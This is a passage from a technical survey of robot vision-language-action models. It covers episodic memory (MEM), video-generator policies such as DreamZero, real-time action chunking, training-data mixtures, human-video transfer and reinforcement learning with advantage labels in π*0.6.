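A planner that receives only the current images, like Hi Robot's, still has no record of what is in the cupboard. Giving it all the earlier frames would supply that record, but the robot would wait too long for each chunk of actions. At 256 tokens an image, one minute of video from four cameras at one frame a second comes to 61,440 tokens.

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), a Physical Intelligence paper, describes a memory system that stores the distant past as text and the last few seconds as images. Each time the upper model chooses a step, it also rewrites a short note of past events. If the note records that the robot has put a plate away and gone to the counter, the next version might add that it is now holding a bowl. To make training examples, the researchers gave a language model the steps of each recording, marked as successes or failures,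 and told it to keep only what would matter later. It might reduce three descriptions of coloured bowls to "three bowls".

A list of every earlier command worked significantly worse than the rewritten notes. In a demonstration, "pick up bowl" usually appears once, because the operator succeeds the first time. A robot may fail three times, so its list contains "pick up bowl" three times, a pattern that rarely occurs in training. The rewritten note stays the same until the robot has the bowl.

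MEM handles recent frames by changing the attention pattern in the visual encoder. In most layers, patches exchange information only within their own frame. In every fourth layer, each patch also receives information from the same position in earlier frames. The upper layers then discard the old frames, so the backbone gets no more image tokens than it would without memory. For K frames of n patches, full attention in one layer compares n²K² pairs of patches, while this version compares Kn² + nK². With six frames of 256 patches, that is about 0.4 million pairs instead of 2.4 million. The method adds no weights and initially leaves the encoder's output for a single image unchanged, so a developer can start from an existing VLM.

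Torne and colleagues added MEM to π0.6 and tested it on tasks that need recall. In one, a person hides an object in one of four drawers and the robot has to fetch it. Without memory, π0.6 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, the same as chance. It also performed at chance, 50 per cent, when deciding whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder. Simpler kinds of memory helped on some tasks, but only MEM did well on all the recall tasks. A record of past joint positions, for example, helps count the robot's own scoops but doesn't show which drawer the person used.

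The longest tests were cleaning a kitchen and fetching everything for a recipe, which can require up to 15 minutes of memory. The robot needed both parts of MEM, the past frames and the text notes. Without past frames, it sometimes kept washing the same plate indefinitely. The text notes helped it keep track of completed steps and close the doors it had opened. Each policy had only ten trials per task or recipe, so these tests are better evidence that each part helps than of how much it helps.

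Memory also helped with a short task, opening a fridge whose hinges could be on either side. The researchers trained versions with and without memory on the same human corrections, but only the version with memory received the failed attempt as part of its input. It learned to try the other side after a failure, while the version without memory tended to repeat its mistake.

Earlier studies had found that adding past frames can make a policy worse, because the network learns to continue its previous movement instead of responding to the scene. MEM, however, matched π0.6 on tasks that need no recall, such as folding laundry and building boxes. Torne and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their pretraining data, which included internet videos. They cite the fact that a version that first received past frames during fine-tuning was noticeably worse at using them.

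MEM covers only a single episode, and its frame memory reached at most 54 seconds in these experiments. Other researchers are trying to extend visual memory. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's RoboTTT handles about a thousand times as much visual context as leading policies. *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) describes MemoryWAM, which keeps recent frames, frames from the boundaries between events, and compressed summaries.

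### Policies built on video generators

A VLM learns mostly from still pictures and text. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), Ye, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that this helps a robot identify which object an instruction means but not work out how to make an unfamiliar movement, such as untying a shoelace. They built a policy called DreamZero, which they class as a world action model, from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a picture and a description. DreamZero has no VLM, so it counts as a VLA only under the broader of the two definitions given earlier.

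DreamZero generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching commands together, using flow matching for both. Leaving out the joint angles, its task is

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video).

The video generator already approximates the first factor, which predicts how the scene will develop. The second factor, called inverse dynamics, gives the commands that would produce the movement in the video. A single network learns both. After the robot moves, real camera frames replace the generated ones in the model's stored context, which stops errors in the video from building up.

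For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of varied recordings from two-armed AgiBot G1 robots. They trained DreamZero, GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on these recordings and tested them in unseen places with unseen objects. The VLAs in the table below had also learned from thousands of hours of other robot data. The tests with a one-armed Franka robot used the public DROID dataset instead.

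| Test | Measure | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, ten seen tasks | Task progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, ten unseen tasks | Task progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, twenty unseen tasks | Task progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, twenty unseen tasks | Success rate | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The AgiBot results come from 80 attempts per model in each row, and the gaps are large. On the Franka, a success rate of 22.5 per cent means nine successes in 40 attempts, compared with five for the best VLA, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Partial credit inflates the VLAs' scores on unseen tasks, because they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

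DreamZero is several times larger than the VLAs it beat. To check whether size explained the result, Ye and colleagues trained VLAs with 5 and 14 billion parameters on the same recordings, starting from VLM weights with no earlier robot training. Both scored zero on easy pick-and-place tasks, while DreamZero scored 21 per cent at the smaller size and 50 per cent at the larger. Size alone does not explain its lead, but these VLAs failed to learn the tasks at all, so they are poor substitutes for well-trained ones. They also followed GR00T's design, so the test does not cover models that also learn from FAST tokens.

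DreamZero's advantage was smaller after fine-tuning on particular chores. It did clearly better than the best VLAs at packing fruit, but about the same at folding shirts and clearing tables. Ye and colleagues expect it to do poorly at work that needs sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. Most of its failures started with a wrong movement in the generated video, which the robot then carried out, so better video generators should make better policies.

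Generating video is also slow. A basic version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds per chunk on one graphics processor. Most of the speedup came from using two processors, reusing intermediate results and storing numbers less precisely. The final change reduced the number of flow-matching steps from four to one. On its own, this lowered progress on table clearing from 83 to 52 per cent, because the commands then depended on video that was still mostly noise. Training the model to produce finished commands from noisy video raised the figure to 74 per cent, with a standard error of about ten points.

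The final version takes 150 milliseconds per prediction, or about seven predictions a second, on two GB200s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that current VLAs make more than 20 a second on consumer graphics cards. A VLA therefore still needs less computing power for familiar movements, which is especially useful if the computer has to fit on the robot.

Some developers combine the two approaches. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a VLA that can take generated images of the next subgoal as input. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an action expert features from both a VLM and a frozen world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change. The system succeeded in 81.9 per cent of attempts on six real-robot tasks, compared with 66.2 per cent for π0.5. When trained on 5,000 hours of data instead of 20,000, it succeeded in only 57.6 per cent, so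 the result depends at least as much on the amount of data as on the world model.

NVIDIA has moved its main robot model towards video prediction. GR00T N1.6 was still a VLA, built for full-body control of humanoids, according to The Robot Report. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reports an early release of N1.7 and a preview of its successor, N2, which is based on DreamZero. In November 2026, NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, which predicts future frames and actions with a single diffusion network. The series still has two levels, because a separate reasoning model plans the steps and checks the results.

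NVIDIA reports that GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts across 50 tasks that the test robot had never performed, and in 95 per cent after five demonstrations of each. With the reasoning model in charge, it assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding 97 or 98 times out of 100 with each. NVIDIA's figures are for the complete system, so they do not measure how much video prediction contributed. A faster version, Turbo, needs about 124 milliseconds per prediction.

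### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

Many robots stop after each chunk of commands and wait for the model to produce the next one. The pauses waste time and make the arm move differently from the smooth demonstrations the model was trained on. Starting the computation early avoids the pause, but the robot keeps moving while the model computes. If the model takes 240 milliseconds and the robot receives 50 commands a second, the robot carries out 12 more commands from the old chunk before the new one is ready. By then, the first 12 commands of the new chunk are out of date.

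Even if the robot skips those 12 commands, the arm can still jerk when it switches chunks. This happens if, for example, the old chunk was moving a cup past a kettle on the left and the new one goes past on the right. Averaging the two chunks could send the arm into the kettle.

Black and colleagues solve this with real-time chunking, which treats the new chunk like a photograph with a missing part. The old chunk already determines the next 12 commands, so the method fixes them at the start of the new one and has flow matching fill in the rest to fit. At each flow-matching step, an extra term pulls the new chunk towards the fixed commands. With 50-command chunks and a new computation every 25 commands, the new chunk has three parts:

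- Commands 1 to 12 match the old chunk, because the robot will carry them out anyway.
- Commands 13 to 25 overlap with the rest of the old chunk. The pull towards the old values weakens along this stretch, so the model can still respond to the new images.
- Commands 26 to 50 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and nothing constrains them directly.

Real-time chunking needs no retraining, but the extra term raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black and colleagues tested it on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, in 480 trials across all methods. They also added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking maintained its throughput, while a robot that waited between chunks slowed steadily as the delay grew. At the longer delays, averaging overlapping chunks shook the arms so much that it triggered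 the robot's safety stop. Without added delay, real-time chunking had the highest throughput, but its lead was not statistically significant.

Real-time chunking also improved accuracy. On the candle task, where a robot cannot retry a failed match, it finished with a much better score than waiting did. A later version simulates the delay during training, which avoids the extra computation when the robot runs. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) found that this version performed as well as the original on real robots and better at long delays in simulation. However, developers have to choose the range of delays in advance, and the model can no longer use the later part of the old chunk as a loose guide.

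*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's input instead. If a joint is at 30 degrees and the two commands still to come will move it by 1 and then 2 degrees, VLASH gives the model a joint angle of 33 degrees, where the new chunk will begin. Existing VLAs made too little use of joint angles for this to work without further training, so the researchers fine-tuned them on examples that pair one image with several later joint positions, each with its own correct actions. The model then has to use the joint angles to tell the examples apart.

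*MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times* (McLeod, 2026) covers VLASH's headline result, a reduction in the longest time a robot can take to react. The worst case occurs when something changes just after the camera takes a picture. A robot that waits between chunks of actions must then finish the current computation, carry out the whole chunk and compute again. This takes D + 2L, where L is the computation time and D is the duration of the chunk. For π0.5 on a data-centre processor, L is 23.2 milliseconds and D is 500 milliseconds, so the delay is 546 milliseconds. VLASH computes continuously while the arm moves, which reduces the delay to 2L, or 46 milliseconds.

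Most of that 11.8-fold improvement comes from computing during the movement, which real-time chunking also does. Tang and colleagues put the worst case for the original version of real-time chunking at 97 milliseconds, so VLASH's advantage over it is about twofold. VLASH made little difference to accuracy on slow simulated tasks. With π0.5 on LIBERO, a delay of three control steps lowered success from 96.8 to 94.6 per cent.

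The benefit was clearest in fast games. Running on a laptop, π0.5 with VLASH returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves, while the original real-time chunking, plain switching and waiting returned none. In a whack-a-mole game it averaged 28.8 hits a round, compared with 11.0 for real-time chunking. The researchers did not test the training-time version in either game. All the methods moved the arm at double speed by merging neighbouring commands, a technique for which Tang and colleagues cite Figure's work on Helix in parcel handling. VLASH calculates where the robot's arm will be when the new chunk starts, but it still takes the ball's position from the last camera image.

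## What web images, robot datasets and human video each add to training

Robot demonstrations are too scarce to teach a VLA everything it needs, so developers add web images, recordings from other laboratories' robots and video of people using their hands. Robots usually learn from their own practice later, after imitation. Experiments that add or remove one source at a time suggest that web images mainly help a robot recognise things and follow instructions, and that it still has to learn new movements from recordings of robots or people moving.

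### A training mixture in numbers

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the robotics team of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes its training data in more detail than most papers. The team used 147 million vision-language samples, which pair a picture with text such as a question and its answer, and 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot. General material makes up 78 per cent of the vision-language samples, and the rest concern robot work, such as where a gripper should touch an object. Licensed recordings of real robots account for 7,530 of the robot hours, simulation for 4,295 and six public datasets for 3,235.

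The size of a data source does not determine how often a model trains on it. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports both source size and training frequency for NEO-VLA, a model with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. In the table below, a step is one recorded moment in an episode.

| Source | Hours | Share of stored steps | Share of steps drawn in training |
|---|---|---|---|
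| InternData-A1 (simulated) | 3,646 | 42.4% | 15.0% |
| AgiBot-World | 2,617 | 30.4% | 22.9% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 1,161 | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| DROID | 199 | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Five other real-robot sources | over 2,300 | 22.7% | 47.8% |

Training samples each DROID step about 14 times as often as each simulated step. Open X-Embodiment supplies 12 per cent of the hours but only 3 per cent of the steps, because its recordings have about seven steps per second, compared with 30 for AgiBot-World.

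Developers commonly set these shares with a rule of the form

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α,

where nᵢ is the number of steps in dataset i and pᵢ is its share of the draws. With α = 1, the shares match the raw sizes, and with α = 0, every dataset gets the same share. Meituan's team uses α = ½ in its second training stage, so a dataset with 100 times as many frames supplies ten times as many examples. NEO-VLA's shares for real robots fit an α of about 0.43. A value below 1 stops one huge dataset from dominating, but the model sees the small datasets over and over.

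Developers choose both how often a model trains on vision-language data and how much the resulting error counts. *Rho* (2026) describes a model that spends one update in ten on such data and multiplies the error by 0.02. NEO-VLA adds the data at every other step and Meituan's model at every step, both with a multiplier of 0.1. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the proportions of the mixture, with robot data making up about half of it for one VLM and two thirds for another. A figure such as "10 per cent web data" therefore means little without the multiplier.

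### Starting from web data and keeping it

Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 in three ways and tested the results on objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were absent from the robot data.

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, robot data only | 9% | not tested |
| Web-trained VLM, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Web-trained VLM, then robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

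The largest gain, from 9 to 42 per cent, comes from starting with a web-trained VLM, but it exaggerates the value of web data. RT-1, a far smaller model with no VLM, scored 32 per cent in the same categories after training on the same demonstrations. A network with 5 billion parameters apparently cannot learn well from so few demonstrations if it starts from random weights. RT-1's score is therefore a fairer estimate of what the robot data could achieve alone.

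Keeping web data in the mixture during robot training (co-training) raised the large model's average success rate by 11 percentage points and the small model's by two. The large model did not get worse in any category. The small model rose from 24 to 60 per cent on the easier unseen objects but fell from 50 to 29 per cent on the harder backgrounds. Its two-point average gain could be noise, because each instruction was tested between one and five times and the results have no margins of error.

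On tasks from its training data, RT-2's two versions scored 91 and 93 per cent, about the same as RT-1's 92. Brohan and colleagues also tested instructions that appeared nowhere in the robot data, such as "push coke can on top of heart". RT-2 could often carry these out because it had learned from robot data how to move cans and from the web what a heart looks like. Web data did not give it new movements, however, and it did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or grasping an object by a specific part such as the handle.

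Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, found a similar pattern with a newer model that controls wheeled two-armed robots in homes. They trained a version without web data and tested it on four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms, with ten trials of each. It did worse overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another test, the robot had to pick out one named object from five. The version without web data did significantly worse when the object belonged to a category missing from the robot data, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. It was also significantly worse at choosing the next step of a chore.

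The results for individual chores fit this explanation. When the web data were removed, performance got worse at putting items in a drawer, which requires recognising many kinds of objects, but hardly changed at putting dishes in the sink. However, with only ten trials per chore, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on movement.

Fan and colleagues report a much larger benefit from co-training on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. They trained the models in tidy scenes and tested them in scenes with clutter and different backgrounds, lighting and table heights. NEO-VLA succeeded in 69.4 per cent of attempts when its final training included vision-language data, and in 10.7 per cent when that training used only robot data. The robot-only version could no longer produce valid text, while the co-trained version lost at most 1.5 points on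 any of five image question-answering tests.

NEO-VLA's design may explain some of the gap. Most VLAs have a separate visual encoder, whereas NEO-VLA passes image patches through a few simple layers straight into the backbone. Robot training therefore changes the same weights that interpret both images and words, and may erase more of what they learned earlier. The comparison also lacks a score for the robot-only version in tidy scenes, so it is hard to tell whether that version lost its ability to cope with unfamiliar scenes or became a poor policy everywhere.

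Even with co-training, NEO-VLA handles reworded instructions and altered objects much better than changes that require different movements. On LIBERO-Pro, a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time with reworded instructions and 84.3 per cent with altered objects, but only 3.0 per cent with objects in new positions and 6.3 per cent with new task goals.

However, web pretraining provides more than the names of objects. Fan and colleagues froze three web-trained backbones and trained only an action expert on robot data. The models scored between 79.5 and 90.9 per cent on LIBERO, whereas Driess and colleagues' frozen model scored zero on a real robot. LIBERO is easier, so both results can be right. NEO-VLA scored 90.9 per cent when its expert drew on layers throughout the 40-layer backbone, compared with 86.7 per cent when the expert was limited to the last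 28. Early layers tend to keep fine spatial detail that later layers lose, and controlling a gripper requires knowing where an edge is as well as what the object is called.

Some kinds of vision-language data seem more useful than others. Meituan's team added eight kinds to the same model's training, one at a time, and tested it on CALVIN. Without the added data, the model completed an average of 3.83 out of five instructions. Training it to mark an object and the point where a gripper should touch it raised this to 4.10, and training it on descriptions of the scene raised it to 4.08. Training it only to point at objects gave 3.81. The results table has no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

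Other training data is there mainly to help preserve the VLM's general reasoning while the model learns to move. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists charts, visual puzzles and science problems among the data used for this. The training data also includes text in several languages, partly so that people can give the robot instructions in them.

### Training on other laboratories' robots

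Open X-Embodiment covers many kinds of robot, but its recordings are short. Episodes in the portion that Fan and colleagues kept average 3.5 seconds, compared with about a minute in AgiBot-World. DROID uses only one type of arm but records it in many places, with about 76,000 demonstrations (350 hours) from 564 scenes.

The Open X-Embodiment consortium used part of its collection to train new versions of RT-1 and RT-2, called RT-1-X and RT-2-X. In laboratories with little data, RT-1-X succeeded on average about one and a half times as often as the laboratories' own methods. In laboratories that already had a large dataset, it did worse than a copy of RT-1 trained on that dataset alone. RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters, did not do worse. The consortium concluded that RT-1-X was too small to fit such varied data.

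RT-2-X also provides some evidence that skills can transfer between robots. The consortium tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in a different arm's dataset but not in Google's own data. RT-2-X succeeded about three times as often as RT-2, and removing the other arm's dataset from training reduced much of that gain. Many of these skills involved spatial relations, such as placing one object between two others, so they were more like new combinations of reaching and placing than new kinds of movement. Google later developed a method called motion transfer to carry movements from one robot to another.

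OpenVLA made this kind of training available to outsiders. Kadam and Parsa report that it trained on 970,000 selected episodes from the collection and outperformed RT-2-X with about an eighth of the parameters. Its developers measured a lead of 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, which they attributed partly to having more data than RT-2-X and partly to cleaning the data, for example by removing steps where the recorded command was zero. They also tried adding DROID, but OpenVLA predicted its actions so poorly that they dropped the dataset for the last third of training.

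For π0.5, data from other robots mattered more than web data. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in around 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first training phase. The rest came from sources including arms fixed in place in other homes, various laboratory robots, and the web. Removing the data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made the model significantly worse at chores, and removing both made it worse still.

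Black and colleagues also trained a model on wheeled-robot data alone, including recordings from the test homes. It still did much worse than a model trained on all the sources, so the home recordings evidently did not make up for having too few examples of movement.

The wording attached to robot recordings can also matter. People labelled π0.5's demonstrations with short steps such as "pick up pillow", and the model learned to predict these labels along with the commands. It kept much of the benefit even when it wrote out no steps during a chore. Experts also added examples of good planning by directing a trained robot through chores one spoken step at a time. These made up about 11 per cent of the planning examples for wheeled robots, but removing them significantly reduced performance.

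### Why pooling can hurt

Suppose two laboratories record the same gripper movement, 5 cm to the left. One stores the gripper's new position, measured from the robot's base. The other stores the change in position, measured from the camera's point of view. They also differ on whether 0 means an open or a closed gripper. A network that trains on both datasets without conversion or labels will receive contradictory answers for similar images.

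Meituan's team converts everything to one format. Each arm has ten numbers: three for the gripper's position, six for its orientation and one for how far it has closed. The positions use a common origin between the robot's shoulders, so converting a recorded gripper pose means multiplying it by a fixed matrix for that robot:

pose in common frame = (robot base to common frame) × (pose in robot's frame).

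A two-armed robot uses all 20 numbers. For a one-armed robot, training ignores the unused ones. π0.5 keeps two formats, joint positions and gripper poses, and adds a tag to the instruction to indicate which one to output.

Recordings also contain faults. Operators leave the robot idle before and after a task, cameras freeze, and sensors record impossible joint angles. Meituan's software recalculates the gripper's position from the joint angles and rejects recordings in which the result repeatedly differs from the stored value. The Qwen-RobotManip team draws the robot where its joint angles place it and checks how well the drawing overlaps with the robot in the video. Fan and colleagues often discard only the faulty measurement and keep the rest of the recording.

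Developers can start with the same dataset and end up with very different training data because they filter it differently. NEO-VLA trained on 679 hours of RoboCOIN, a public dataset of two-armed robots, while Meituan's model used 311 hours, partly because Meituan's team excludes any segment in which the robot's base moves. Instead of filtering out flawed demonstrations, developers can also keep them and label them as flawed, as Physical Intelligence does for π0.7.

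Clean data in a common format can still do harm. He and Xu call it negative transfer when a policy does worse with extra data than it would with the target robot's data alone, given the same budget for that robot. They use a bound from learning theory to explain how this can happen:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × (difference between source and target) + λ*.

Here, the source is the borrowed data and the target is the job the robot has to do. The last term, λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single model of the chosen type can achieve on both. Adding more borrowed data of the same kind can reduce the first term but not the other two. The second term is large if the cameras or rooms look different, and λ* is large if similar images require incompatible actions. Strictly, the bound applies only to yes-or-no predictions, so He and Xu treat it only as a guide to what might go wrong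 with robots.

Pooled datasets can also let a model infer the task from the setting instead of the instruction. If every recording with a green table shows someone stacking blocks, the model can learn to stack blocks whenever it sees a green table. It will do well in training but fail when someone asks it to clear the green table. Adding more recordings of blocks being stacked on green tables reinforces the shortcut. The remedy is to record several tasks in each place and each task in several places.

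### Learning from human hands

Human video is easier to collect than robot data, but it contains no motor commands. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treats a person as another kind of robot. Volunteers wore a camera on the head and, in some recordings, one on each wrist. Software tracked 17 points on the hands and calculated a gripper-like pose from the palm, middle finger and ring finger. The software could not reliably estimate how far a hand had closed, so the model learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

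The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human video and robot data for the most similar task. Each task had three to five hours of human video, which covered something the robot data lacked.

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
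| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The percentages for the spice rack and dresser are success rates, while those for the other tasks are the share of objects or eggs placed correctly. Results improved on all four tasks, but the gains depended on how varied π0.5's robot pretraining had been. When Kareer and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on models with less varied pretraining, human video brought little or no benefit. It helped only once pretraining covered enough tasks, places and kinds of robot.

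The gains may arise because varied pretraining teaches the model to represent similar actions in similar ways, whichever body performs them. The researchers compared the backbone's internal features for human and robot recordings. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot features formed separate groups, and they overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied. The gains rose with the overlap, which fits this explanation but does not prove that one caused the other.

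None of the four tasks required a new movement. With robot data alone, the model could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it placed eggs of different colours almost at random. It learned a sorting rule from the human video. In the other tasks, the video showed it a place or a set of objects. These are useful lessons from a few hours of video, but they are closer to what web images provide than to a new manual skill.

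Handheld grippers avoid some of the problems of hand tracking. A person works with a device shaped like a robot's gripper, often called a UMI, which records its own movement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained first on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, mostly from such devices, and then on a smaller set from many kinds of robot. The first set is far larger than any robot dataset mentioned so far. However, Kareer and colleagues point out that carrying a device makes it hard to work naturally.

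### How much more data helps

Black and colleagues tested the effect of data variety separately from the amount of data by training versions of π0.5 on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct examples for each version. Performance in unseen mock homes generally improved with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one also trained on data from the test homes. With more locations, the model also got better at picking the named object, though it improved more slowly for unfamiliar categories than for familiar ones.

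Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, Meituan's model succeeded in 15.7 per cent of attempts after training on about 13,600 hours of robot data, while Xiaomi's scored 13.9 per cent after more than 100,000 hours. Meituan's lead comes mainly from memory tasks, on which its model scored 39.2 per cent and Xiaomi's 6.6. Meituan's team had added a record of past movements for this test. Xiaomi's model was well ahead on generalisation, precision and long tasks. These differences complicate the Meituan team's claim that its score is a sign that the model uses data efficiently.

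Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, ran a more controlled test for human video. They used between 1 and 100 per cent of a collection of about 1,850 hours and kept the amount of training on robot data fixed. They then measured how accurately the model predicted movements in robot recordings it had not seen, and fitted the results with

E(p) = a + b log₁₀ p,

where E is the squared error in the wrist's change of position, p is the percentage of human video used, and b is the change in error for each tenfold increase. Going from 1 to 100 per cent reduced a VLA's error by 20.2 per cent on a real two-armed robot and by 14.6 per cent on a simulated one. Since the error is squared, the larger figure means that a typical miss became about 11 per cent smaller, in return for 100 times as much video. The fit covers only that range and cannot hold indefinitely, because a line that keeps falling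 would eventually predict a negative error.

Errors were also lower when each clip showed a complete action and had a detailed caption than when recordings were uncut or captions were only two words long. Training on a single source of human video gave errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as training on a similar amount from several sources, though Yuan and colleagues caution that differences in robot supervision also contributed to that gap.

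More human video did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist turned or where the fingertips went. The researchers suspect that only larger movements, such as reaching, carry over, because of tracking errors and the differences between human and robot hands. However, Yuan and colleagues cite *HumanScale*, in which carefully selected human demonstrations were more useful for pretraining than an equal amount of robot data.

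After further training on robot data, the VLA pretrained on all the human video succeeded in 43.8 per cent of simulated trials (about 105 of 240), compared with 38.3 per cent (about 92) for the version pretrained on 1 per cent of it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. A policy built on a video generator improved by a similar amount, from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent.

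## Reinforcement learning after imitation

A robot that imitates a slow, careful operator will also be slow, and demonstrations seldom show it how to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning (RL) is meant to address both problems through practice. The robot attempts the task and receives a score called a reward, and training makes it more likely to repeat the actions that led to high scores.

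When the robot goes wrong, a person can take over and correct it, which supplies part of what imitation lacks. Amin and colleagues point out that this works only if the person steps in at the right moment and then does the task well. Corrections also do little to make the robot faster. The researchers collected none for T-shirt folding because the robot was already so close to the expert's pace that good corrections were hard to give.

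Fine-tuning a model only on recordings of recoveries can make it perform worse. *RECALL* (2026) compares fine-tuning on new recovery data alone with fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new data. The mixture gave an overall success rate of 72.4 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for the best comparable model trained only on new data. That model became much worse at tasks it used to do well, and it succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of attempts at the tasks the new recordings covered.

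### Why standard methods suit simulators better than robots

The usual way to learn from rewards is a policy gradient, which changes the network's weights in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(a | o).

Here π(a | o) is the probability of action chunk a given observation o, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour. Training makes the action more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

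A model that outputs tokens can calculate π(a | o) by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. A flow-matching model can't do this because its network outputs only the directions in which to move the noise. Calculating the probability of the finished action chunk requires accounting for many paths through the noise.

Policy gradients also need fresh data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used version, collects new attempts with the updated policy after each small update. A simulator can run thousands of attempts at once, but a real robot takes minutes to make one coffee. Amin and colleagues tried a variant of PPO that approximates the missing probability and reuses stored attempts. They had to keep its updates very small to keep training stable, and they had trouble improving on the starting policy.

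### π∗0.6 and advantage labels

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, from November 2025, avoids policy gradients by turning practice back into imitation with labels. The company calls the method RECAP. It starts with a copy of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations of one task, then repeats these steps:

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. An operator takes over in some attempts, and a person marks each one as a success or a failure.
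2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. A program uses those predictions to calculate the advantage of each action and label it positive or negative.
4. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input.

When the robot works, its input always contains the positive label.

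The reward in step 2 is −1 for every time step, with 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still to go. To judge an action, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement:

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain. The robot takes 50 steps, and the prediction falls to 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = +50, so the robot is 50 steps, or one second, ahead of the forecast. If the prediction is still 400 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50, because the robot has used a second without getting closer to finishing.

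Comparing predictions in this way helps find the action that caused a failure. A robot making espresso may pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle but have no trouble until it tries to lock the basket into the machine. A good value function's prediction drops at the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label.

An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which can be above zero. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they raised it so that only about 10 per cent did. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the expert's action was good.

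The labels change how often the policy chooses each action. In theory, asking for positive actions gives a new policy

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × p(positive | a, o)^β,

where β is normally 1. Suppose the robot grasped the portafilter straight in 30 per cent of attempts and at an angle in the other 70. If 80 per cent of the straight grasps earned a positive label but only 20 per cent of the angled ones did, the new policy grasps it straight 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 per cent, of the time. With β at 2, the figure rises to 87 per cent, though high values can make a robot's movements too aggressive. The training itself still uses ordinary flow matching, so nobody has to calculate the probability of a chunk.

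In this example, RECAP can favour the better of two grasps, but it has no special means of finding a third. New behaviour has to come from randomness in the policy or from a person's correction.

### What practice did for π∗0.6

For each task, the models practised and were tested on two-armed robots. The table compares the final models with versions that had learned from demonstrations but had not yet practised.

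| Task and time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
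| Cardboard boxes, 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell after the first round, then improved about twofold |

Final success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. The T-shirt task shows most clearly that practice added speed, because its success rate was already close to the maximum before practice began. Most of the remaining failures with the boxes happened because the robot ran out of time.

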